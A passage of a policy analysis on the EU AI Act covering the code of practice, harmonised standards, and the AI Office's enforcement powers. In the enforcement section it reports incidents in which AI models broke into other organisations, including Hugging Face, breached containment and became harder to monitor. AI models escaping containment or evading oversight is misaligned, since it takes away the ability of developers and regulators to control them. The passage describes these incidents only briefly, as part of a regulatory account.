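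Breaking a commitment is not automatically illegal either. The European Commission says the code "does not impose obligations". To fine a signatory that skipped a promised test, the Commission would have to show that it had breached the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to have both the Act and the code fully enforced. Strictly speaking, the Commission can enforce only the Act, though a broken commitment may be good evidence of a breach.

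Signing has practical advantages. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they benefit from increased trust. In the first year, if signatories had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office treated them as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect smaller fines. Bertuzzi also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

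That accusation goes too far, because Meta refused to sign the code and can still sell its models in the EU. But the code still affects companies that reject it. They have to report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance in a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code informs how the Commission judges the measures they use instead.

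The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* infers from these requests that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". The Act is more flexible, since it requires providers that have not signed to comply with its articles by other adequate means, but not with the code's chapters. Suppose a developer controls a risk by keeping its model on a few supervised machines, and therefore skips some of the code's safeguards. A gap analysis against the code would record those safeguards as missing, and the developer would have to persuade the AI Office that it did not need them.

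### What does "approved" mean?

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code must show other adequate means of compliance. Neither article specifies who approves a code or how. Under the original Article 56, the AI Office and the Board "assess" a code, but only the Commission can "approve" one, by an implementing act.

On one reading, a code was approved only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act. The wording supports this, as did a Commission FAQ that linked approval by implementing act to the code's use in demonstrating compliance. On this reading, however, no approved code has ever existed. OpenAI, which signed the code, would then be in the same legal position as Meta, which did not, and would have to justify its measures separately.

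The other reading is that a positive adequacy assessment counts as approval, so signatories have been able to rely on the code since 1 August 2025. The Commission adopted this reading in its guidelines of 18 July 2025, eight days after the experts delivered the code. The reading also matches the GDPR, under which a data protection authority first approves a code of conduct and the Commission can then give it general validity.

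The second reading is better because under it each step has its own effect. Under the first, a positive assessment would have changed almost nothing for the companies, and since the Digital Omnibus, no provider could ever rely on any code. Legislators could still easily have replaced "approved" with "assessed as adequate" in Articles 53 and 55. Few companies can have suffered from the confusion so far, since the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect.

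The Omnibus also ended a dispute over the meaning of "general validity", a term the Act never defined. The copyright co-chair thinks general validity would have made the code the only acceptable way to show compliance, even for companies that had not signed. On a milder reading, the code would have remained one option among several. If the co-chair is right, the Commission could have imposed the code on Meta without a new law and has now lost that power.

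The Commission still has one alternative, which is to write "common rules" by implementing act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* allows this if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, and also allowed it if no code was finished by 2 August 2025. This gave companies a reason to cooperate during the drafting, because the Commission's own rules might have been stricter and would have been mandatory. Before the Commission could use this power now, the AI Office would have to reverse its assessment of the code or reject a future version.

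### The template that nobody can decline

The AI Office itself handled one subject, the "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the issues that a code should cover, but Article 53 requires the summary to follow a template from the AI Office. The Office therefore wrote the template "in parallel and independently from the Code", as the European Commission put it in March 2025. Jones Day (2025) dates the template's publication to July 2025, the same month as the code.

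The template is compulsory for companies whether or not they have signed the code. A developer that finds the code's copyright chapter too strict can respect copyright in another way and explain how. But if it thinks the template reveals too much about its data, it can only complete the template anyway or argue, at the risk of a fine, that the AI Office has asked for more than the Act allows.

Participants in the code had much less influence over the template. They could respond to three full drafts of the code, but the AI Office showed them its preliminary ideas for the template only once and let them comment in writing. The template therefore went through less consultation, although it has more legal force. However, the legislature had expressly given the AI Office the task of writing the template, and it is clear who is responsible for the result.

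### Did the companies have too much influence?

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly met the chairs in four plenary meetings, where few of them could speak, though they could ask for separate meetings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports criticism that the process favoured industry over civil society, and *Regulating AI Agents* finds that companies significantly shaped the code.

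The copyright co-chair defends the workshops on three grounds. The first is that Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society may only "support the process". The others are that only providers have to comply with the rules and that they know best how their models work. These are good reasons to ask companies which tests are feasible, but not to give them more say over how much risk is acceptable.

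It is hard to tell how far the workshops changed the text. The law firm Paul, Weiss observes that the final code has less detail on risk frameworks and relies more on general principles. But it is also stricter than the March draft in some respects, such as dropping a delay before the rule on outside evaluation took effect. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that the working group's co-chairs welcomed the result overall and urged everyone to resist attempts to dilute it.

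Companies would have had influence even without separate workshops, because a code that none of them signed would have been useless. The chairs could overrule most participants but could not make Google or OpenAI sign. The copyright co-chair infers that the final text reflected the red lines of all the main parties, since they would not otherwise have completed the signatures and assessments within three weeks. When the code came out, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had recommended it to providers as "aligned with their needs".

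The drafting was therefore a second negotiation, after the trilogues. The parties again had a deadline and a reason to avoid failure, which gave them an incentive to choose words that each could accept. This may partly explain why the code sets precise deadlines for reporting incidents but lets each company set its own limit for acceptable risk, though the experts also had technical reasons to leave that limit open.

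### Who is responsible for the result?

The experts wrote the code, the companies signed it, and the AI Office and the Board assessed it. Nobody controlled all three steps, and the participants never formally voted. If a rule turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can say that independent experts wrote it, and the experts can say that they had no power to give the code legal effect.

Public bodies arguably took responsibility for the code when they found it adequate, because the Commission answers to Parliament and the Board represents elected governments. But the Board had contributed little to the drafting and had only three weeks to consider the final text. The co-chair says that the Commission and the Board "rubber-stamped" it.

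The Digital Omnibus makes responsibility clearer for future versions of the code. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission alone assesses a code, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission will find it harder to share the blame, but national governments have lost their equal say.

Outsiders cannot easily find out why the experts chose particular words. All the chairs had to promise not to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Confidentiality may have helped them to discuss companies' trade secrets and speak frankly with officials. But the AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first reviews will take place before the chairs can speak freely.

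The process was more open than a trilogue in one respect, because the AI Office published three complete drafts while people could still influence the outcome. The public often sees a trilogue's compromise texts only after the deal. Anyone can therefore see which words changed between March and July 2025, but not who asked for the changes.

### Interpreting the code

The code itself now needs interpretation. Its signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined, and that the group first met at the end of January 2026 to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. The taskforce should help companies avoid contradictory readings, and it gives signatories a regular chance to influence how officials understand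 the commitments.

The AI Office can also propose changes to the text. In September 2026 the Commission was still offering the version of 10 July 2025 and had announced no revision. When the AI Office updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign again, so it cannot tighten a commitment for a company that does not agree. The Commission has not said whether a company could continue to rely on the old version.

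The most detailed official attempt at interpretation so far is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October. It concerns Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment has three measures:

- Measure 8.1 requires the company to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.
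- Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. A developer with 30 employees, for example, will want to know whether the head of research can both own a risk and provide assurance that it is under control. A large company may have difficulty deciding which of several committees has oversight.

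To answer such questions, the report interprets the code much as a court would interpret a law. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the measure. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, which means a burden should not exceed what its purpose requires, and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that makes a rule effective. It compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and bases its recommendations on the results.

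These recommendations do not amend the code, so a signatory could defend a different allocation of responsibilities. The report gives a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1. For the other two measures, it sets priorities, and a company still has to judge whether its resources are sufficient and its risk culture is healthy.

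## Harmonised standards and the duties on high-risk systems

The code of practice covers only general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act relies mainly on harmonised standards. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the duty that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. By late 2026, only one standard under the Act gave companies this presumption. The draft standard on risk management leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

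### Three duties and their wording

| Duty | Commission proposal, 2021 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | "Any" residual risk must be acceptable; providers reduce risks "as far as possible" through design | "Relevant" residual risk must be acceptable; providers reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" through design |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Data must be representative, free of errors and complete | Data must be "sufficiently" representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose |
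| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | An "appropriate level" of both; systems must be "resilient" to errors and faults | An "appropriate level" of both; systems must be "as resilient as possible" |

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a provider has added its safeguards. Article 9 requires that this risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it, so the provider decides first.

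Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, trace the phrase "as far as possible" to EU law on medical devices. That law defines the phrase so that manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefits and risks. The Commission left the definition out of its AI proposal. It had taken a strict view of the phrase in 2010, when it objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers consider costs. The European version of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

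Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's 2023 version, under which the risk had to be "reasonably" judged acceptable and the provider had to share its reasoning with the businesses using the system. The negotiators took "technically feasible" from Parliament but dropped both conditions. They also adopted the Council's limit on the whole article, which now covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It is still unclear whether cost counts, for example when a safeguard is technically feasible but so expensive that nobody would buy the product.

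The 2021 wording required data to be free of errors, which was clear but impossible for any large dataset. The Council softened it by adding "to the best extent possible", while Parliament wanted data "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible. The final text combines the two mandates. Both sides thought the original duty was unworkable, so the vagueness here does not hide a dispute. But a provider with two million records could check every one by hand if it spent enough, and Article 10 does not specify how much checking is sufficient.

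The negotiators kept the Commission's "appropriate level" of accuracy but replaced its wording on resilience with Parliament's softer version. They also added a paragraph asking the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, implicitly admitting that nobody yet knew how to measure what the article requires. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use.

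### From a request to a presumption

A harmonised standard normally goes through five steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more European standards bodies.
2. A technical committee of experts drafts the standard.
3. The national standards bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then a formal vote.
4. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
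5. From then on, following the standard brings the presumption of conformity.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards for AI. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request in 2025.

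In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Five of them come from the AI Office unit that supervises the application of the Act. The officials explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them. The Commission says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law.

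The Commission reviews finished standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Two of its criteria are that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to satisfy both for a word like "acceptable", because setting a limit would mean interpreting the Act, and setting none would leave the choice to the provider.

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. It concerns the quality management system that Article 17 requires, which is a provider's internal procedures for developing and monitoring its products. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had published a reference to it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies across sectors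 and covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

A provider that follows EN 18286 can now expect an authority to accept its quality management unless the authority finds evidence against it. This presumption covers only what the standard covers, so if a company with excellent procedures sells an inaccurate system, EN 18286 would not help it defend that system under Article 15. Providers do not have to use the standard, but those that choose another method have to show that their method meets the Act's requirements.

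### What is ready and what is late

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July 2026. Most of the published ones do not give a presumption of conformity. They include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. For the main duties on high-risk systems, the position is as follows:

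| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | German edition of the draft dated November 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Went to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
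| Transparency; human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Went to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |

The Commission originally wanted all the standards by 30 April 2025. Individual drafts have also missed their deadlines. The cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry in August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and was more than eight months late. The logging draft was due in February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and was over 15 months late.

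The first timetable was unrealistic. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission had allowed less than two. In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the standards' structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

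JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing international standards either. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known standard on managing AI, for the quality management duty because it had a fundamentally different concept of risk and a different overall objective. The committee has also been short of specialists. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is an appeal for experts in robustness and accuracy to join.

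In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also allowed a standard to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

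The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is reasonable when it comes to the vote, because experts revise a draft in response to comments from the enquiry, and without a vote the national bodies lose their last chance to reject the revised text. The measures have not met their target either. The German enquiry on risk management ended only seven weeks before the end of 2026, and work on accuracy had barely begun. Meanwhile, the legislature has postponed the duties.

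### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. Article 15 requires the software to have an appropriate level of accuracy. The planned accuracy standard will contain requirements and guidance, but it is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for recruitment, because its scope, as described in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector.

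The draft standard on risk management is further along. It bears on accuracy because a wrong rejection harms the applicant. Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the company sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, tests the system, adds safeguards and evaluates the remaining risk. It has to consider fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The company's criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

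The company tests three versions of its tool on 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 women and 100 men are suitable for the job. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable women rejected | 30 | 22 | 5 |
| Suitable men rejected | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 40 | 46 | 110 |
| Total errors | 80 | 90 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 91% | 88% |
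| Interviews for the employer | 200 | 202 | 300 |

Version A is the most accurate, but it rejects 30% of the suitable women and only 10% of the suitable men. Version B treats the two groups equally and makes slightly more mistakes than A. Version C is the least accurate and requires the employer to hold about 100 more interviews, but it is by far the best for suitable applicants of either sex.

Choosing between the versions means deciding how many suitable applicants a tool may wrongly reject to save an employer time. The company could write an objective criterion that favours any of the three, such as a minimum accuracy of 90% or a maximum of 5% of suitable applicants rejected. Equality law would probably make version A hard to defend, but it does not determine the choice between B and C.

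The draft standard on bias may not settle this either. According to *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, from the German standards body DIN, the draft covers bias that the provider and the deployer (here, the employer) do not want. Whether bias counts as unwanted depends on what they specified for the system, and the applicants, who bear the consequences, do not write that specification.

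Even the accuracy figures depend on a judgement about who counts as suitable. If the company defined "suitable" by whom recruiters hired in the past, 92% accuracy means that the tool usually agrees with those recruiters. A record that a recruiter rejected a woman in 2019 is factually correct even if he rejected her out of prejudice, so a tool trained on data without factual errors can still repeat that prejudice. Article 10 separately requires providers to examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, but the standard that should explain how is unfinished.

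If the Commission accepted the risk management standard with this approach, the company could document its criteria, carry out every step and claim the presumption of conformity with Article 9. An authority that thought the tool rejected too many good applicants would have to show why the risk was unacceptable, and neither the Act nor the standard gives a figure it could cite. It would also learn of the problem late, because makers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance before they sell, without an outside certifier.

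The risk management draft defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not be the latest research, whereas the code of practice defines it as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The draft's definition is easier to meet and to check, and it suits a company that sells recruitment software better than one that develops the most capable models. But for a developer that does both, the same term, used to carry out the same Act, will require more of its models than of its recruitment software.

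### Standards as part of EU law

Because private organisations write harmonised standards, it was long uncertain whether the EU's courts could interpret them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice decided that they could. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that damaged a youth centre in Dublin, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law because the Commission had published its reference and following it created a presumption of conformity. It also relied on the Commission's control over how such standards are made, which includes checking the final draft before publication.

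If an authority and the maker of a recruitment tool disagree about a clause in the risk management standard, a national court can ask the Court of Justice what the clause means. The Court would then interpret a text that neither Parliament nor the Council voted on.

People cannot follow or challenge a law they cannot read, but standards bodies finance their work partly by selling standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards were part of EU law.

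The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It argued in its reply to the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The distinction is legally sound, because a draft does not change anyone's duties. But it leaves the same problem as trilogue documents, which the public often receives after the deal. People can comment on a draft standard during the enquiry, though they may have to buy it to study it properly. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German edition at €173.40 and up. Earlier drafts and the arguments that shaped them stay within the committee.

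### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this objection to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that AI standards will have legal effect and influence fundamental rights, yet a few large companies dominate the drafting and the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including balanced membership and public declarations of interest.

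The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It pointed to a questionnaire on diversity in JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' affiliations, and the independent experts could include consultants with industry clients, whose names the complainant wanted disclosed.

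Other groups do take part. An association of small businesses chairs the working group that drafts the risk management standard, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads one on inclusiveness. The EU also funds such organisations. The consumer association ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, not only on AI.

Participants do not necessarily have a vote, however. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, the ETUC said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Votes go through the national bodies, and the ETUC does not have an expert to send to each of the 34. It described its right to submit an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

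The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups because a strict ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the ban, but it does not justify secrecy, since an expert can name her employer and stay on the committee. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

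The best reply to the complaint is that public bodies make the final decision. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, and Parliament or a member state can object even after publication. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

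That review works well when the Act provides something to compare the standard with. If a standard on logging omitted an event that Article 12 requires systems to record, an official could find the gap. But the word "acceptable" gives an official very little basis for judging whether a standard's limit on wrongful rejections is right. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies under the Act, therefore treats legitimacy, fundamental rights and feasibility as limits on what standards can do.

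The risk management draft partly avoids the objection because it does not set a level of acceptable risk for society. It leaves that to each provider, with an annex of guidance on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights. This is hardly more democratic. A company can set its own criteria without convincing anyone else until an authority asks questions, whereas experts from industry at least have to persuade colleagues from trade unions and consumer groups.

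### Common specifications, the fallback

If standards do not arrive or are not good enough, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, failed to comply with the request or not sufficiently addressed fundamental rights. There must also be no reference to a suitable standard in the Official Journal, and no such reference expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications are implementing acts, so national officials vote on them. Following them brings the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, and a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

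The missed deadline satisfies one of these conditions, but several drafts are now far enough along that the Commission might struggle to show that no reference is expected. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications, though it would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which would not bring the presumption of conformity. In October it proposed to reform standard-setting in general, with clearer deadlines and clearer rules on when it can use common specifications.

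The advantage of common specifications for recruitment tools would be that officials who answer to elected governments would have to approve any limit on wrongful rejections. Those officials would find it as hard as JTC 21 does to choose a limit, and would probably know less about the technology.

Articles 40 and 41 also allow standards and common specifications for general-purpose models. But the request the Commission described in February 2026 covers only high-risk systems, and no request for general-purpose models appears to exist. Without one, the Commission cannot use Article 41 for these models, and their providers can rely only on the code of practice or their own explanation of how they comply.

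## Enforcement by the AI Office and interpretation by the courts

A provider of a general-purpose model will have to satisfy the AI Office long before any dispute reaches a court. To question companies, test models and impose fines, the Office has to decide what terms such as "adequate" require. These decisions are working interpretations. A company that rejects one risks enforcement action, but a court can overturn the interpretation. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, which binds every court and authority in the EU. The Court has not yet interpreted the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so providers have only working interpretations to guide them.

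### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect eight days later, sets out the procedure for using them.

| Power | What the Commission can demand | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | The provider's documentation and any other information necessary to assess compliance | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
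| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Access to the model, including its parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure | It must consult the AI Board, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Steps to comply or reduce risk; restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | Before it demands risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a serious concern about systemic risk |
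| Interim measures (implementing act) | For example, keeping a model off the market | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a provisional finding of a breach |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million | It must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply |

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the limit is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine.

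The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, which gives companies a possible defence when a duty is vague. The GDPR has a similar condition, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that a company meets it if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. A developer could argue that nobody could have known how much security was "adequate". That argument gets weaker as the Commission publishes more guidance, unless the developer followed it.

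The rules on access to models are unusually detailed. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see which tests officials are running. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This could make suitable experts hard to find, because few organisations have learned to test the most advanced models without the cooperation of the companies that make them.

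The power to order interim measures may be challenged in court. The enforcement articles of the original Act do not mention such measures against model providers, and an implementing act is supposed to apply a law without adding to it. A company ordered to keep a model off the market could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature did not grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the interim measure only lets it do so sooner.

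### A small office and its first questions

Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told a member of Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan says the unit that evaluates models has 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the non-profit Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

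The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission has hired outside specialists, including the research organisation METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Office to systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs only a simple majority of the panel and allows the Commission to use its powers.

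With so few staff, asking questions is much easier than testing models. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Most of the detail comes from an interview with Virkkunen in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked over 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about:

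- cybersecurity and physical security, including how they stop people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv reports that companies must answer, and that if one does not, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for not replying.

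The Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at other organisations, including Hugging Face, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

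On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### How a question can settle a meaning

A request for information can change what a duty means in practice, even though it is not a formal interpretation. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for information necessary to assess compliance, so when the Office asks about a practice, it implies that the practice matters for a duty. The company must answer in writing and can be fined for a misleading answer. It will often find it easier to adopt the practice than to explain why it has not.

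The Act mentions outside evaluation, for example, only in a recital, so a company that rejected the code of practice can lawfully test its models in-house. But if the Office asks how much access outside evaluators get, the company would be uncomfortable saying that they get none. If every developer responds by hiring evaluators, the Office will have made outside evaluation a normal expectation without issuing a decision that anyone could challenge.

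Similarly, by asking how companies stop an AI from stealing a model, the Office treats AI as one of the attackers that "adequate" security must resist. The code does the same for its signatories.

But not every question the Office asks implies an interpretation, because it may need the facts to find out whether a duty applies. In the Hugging Face case, for example, it would want to know whether the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market. Answering does not commit either side to a view on unreleased models.

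The Commission's other statements are less neutral. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, adds that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree, arguing that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

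Much of the interpretation happens even less formally. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. These talks let a company correct a mistake before it faces a penalty. However, competitors and the public cannot see which interpretations officials accepted, so other developers may have to work out the same points themselves.

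Even formal proceedings can end without settling what the law requires. Under Article 93, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments better, the Commission could accept the promise without deciding whether Article 55 covers a model that OpenAI never released. That would probably improve safety sooner than a lawsuit, but other developers would not know whether they had the same duty.

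### The routes to court

A question about the AI Act can reach the EU's courts in three ways.

| Route | Who can start it | Where it begins | What the judges can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a Commission decision | The company it addresses; others only if it concerns them directly and individually | General Court | Annul the decision |
| Review of a fine | The company that has to pay | General Court | Also cancel, reduce or increase the fine |
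| Question from a national court | A national judge who needs the answer to decide a case | Court of Justice | Interpret the Act, or rule on whether a Commission act is valid |

A company can go to court only once there is a decision to challenge, and it then has about two months to do so. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot sue merely because the Commission has opened proceedings or sent its objections. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore probably have to wait for the outcome of any proceedings before they could ask a court about the research exemption.

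A simple request for information is probably not open to challenge, but a binding one may be. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a request for information because the Commission had not explained its purpose clearly enough. If the AI Office sent a binding request about unreleased models, the developer could refuse to answer and argue that the Act does not cover them. It would have to be very confident in that argument, because challenging the request in court does not normally suspend it.

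If the Commission's guidelines, such as those that define a general-purpose model by its training computation, have no binding legal effects, nobody can challenge them directly. But in *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), which concerned guidelines from the EU's banking authority, the Court of Justice held that a national court may ask it to rule on whether non-binding guidelines are valid. To use this route, a developer would need a national case in which the guidelines were relevant to the outcome.

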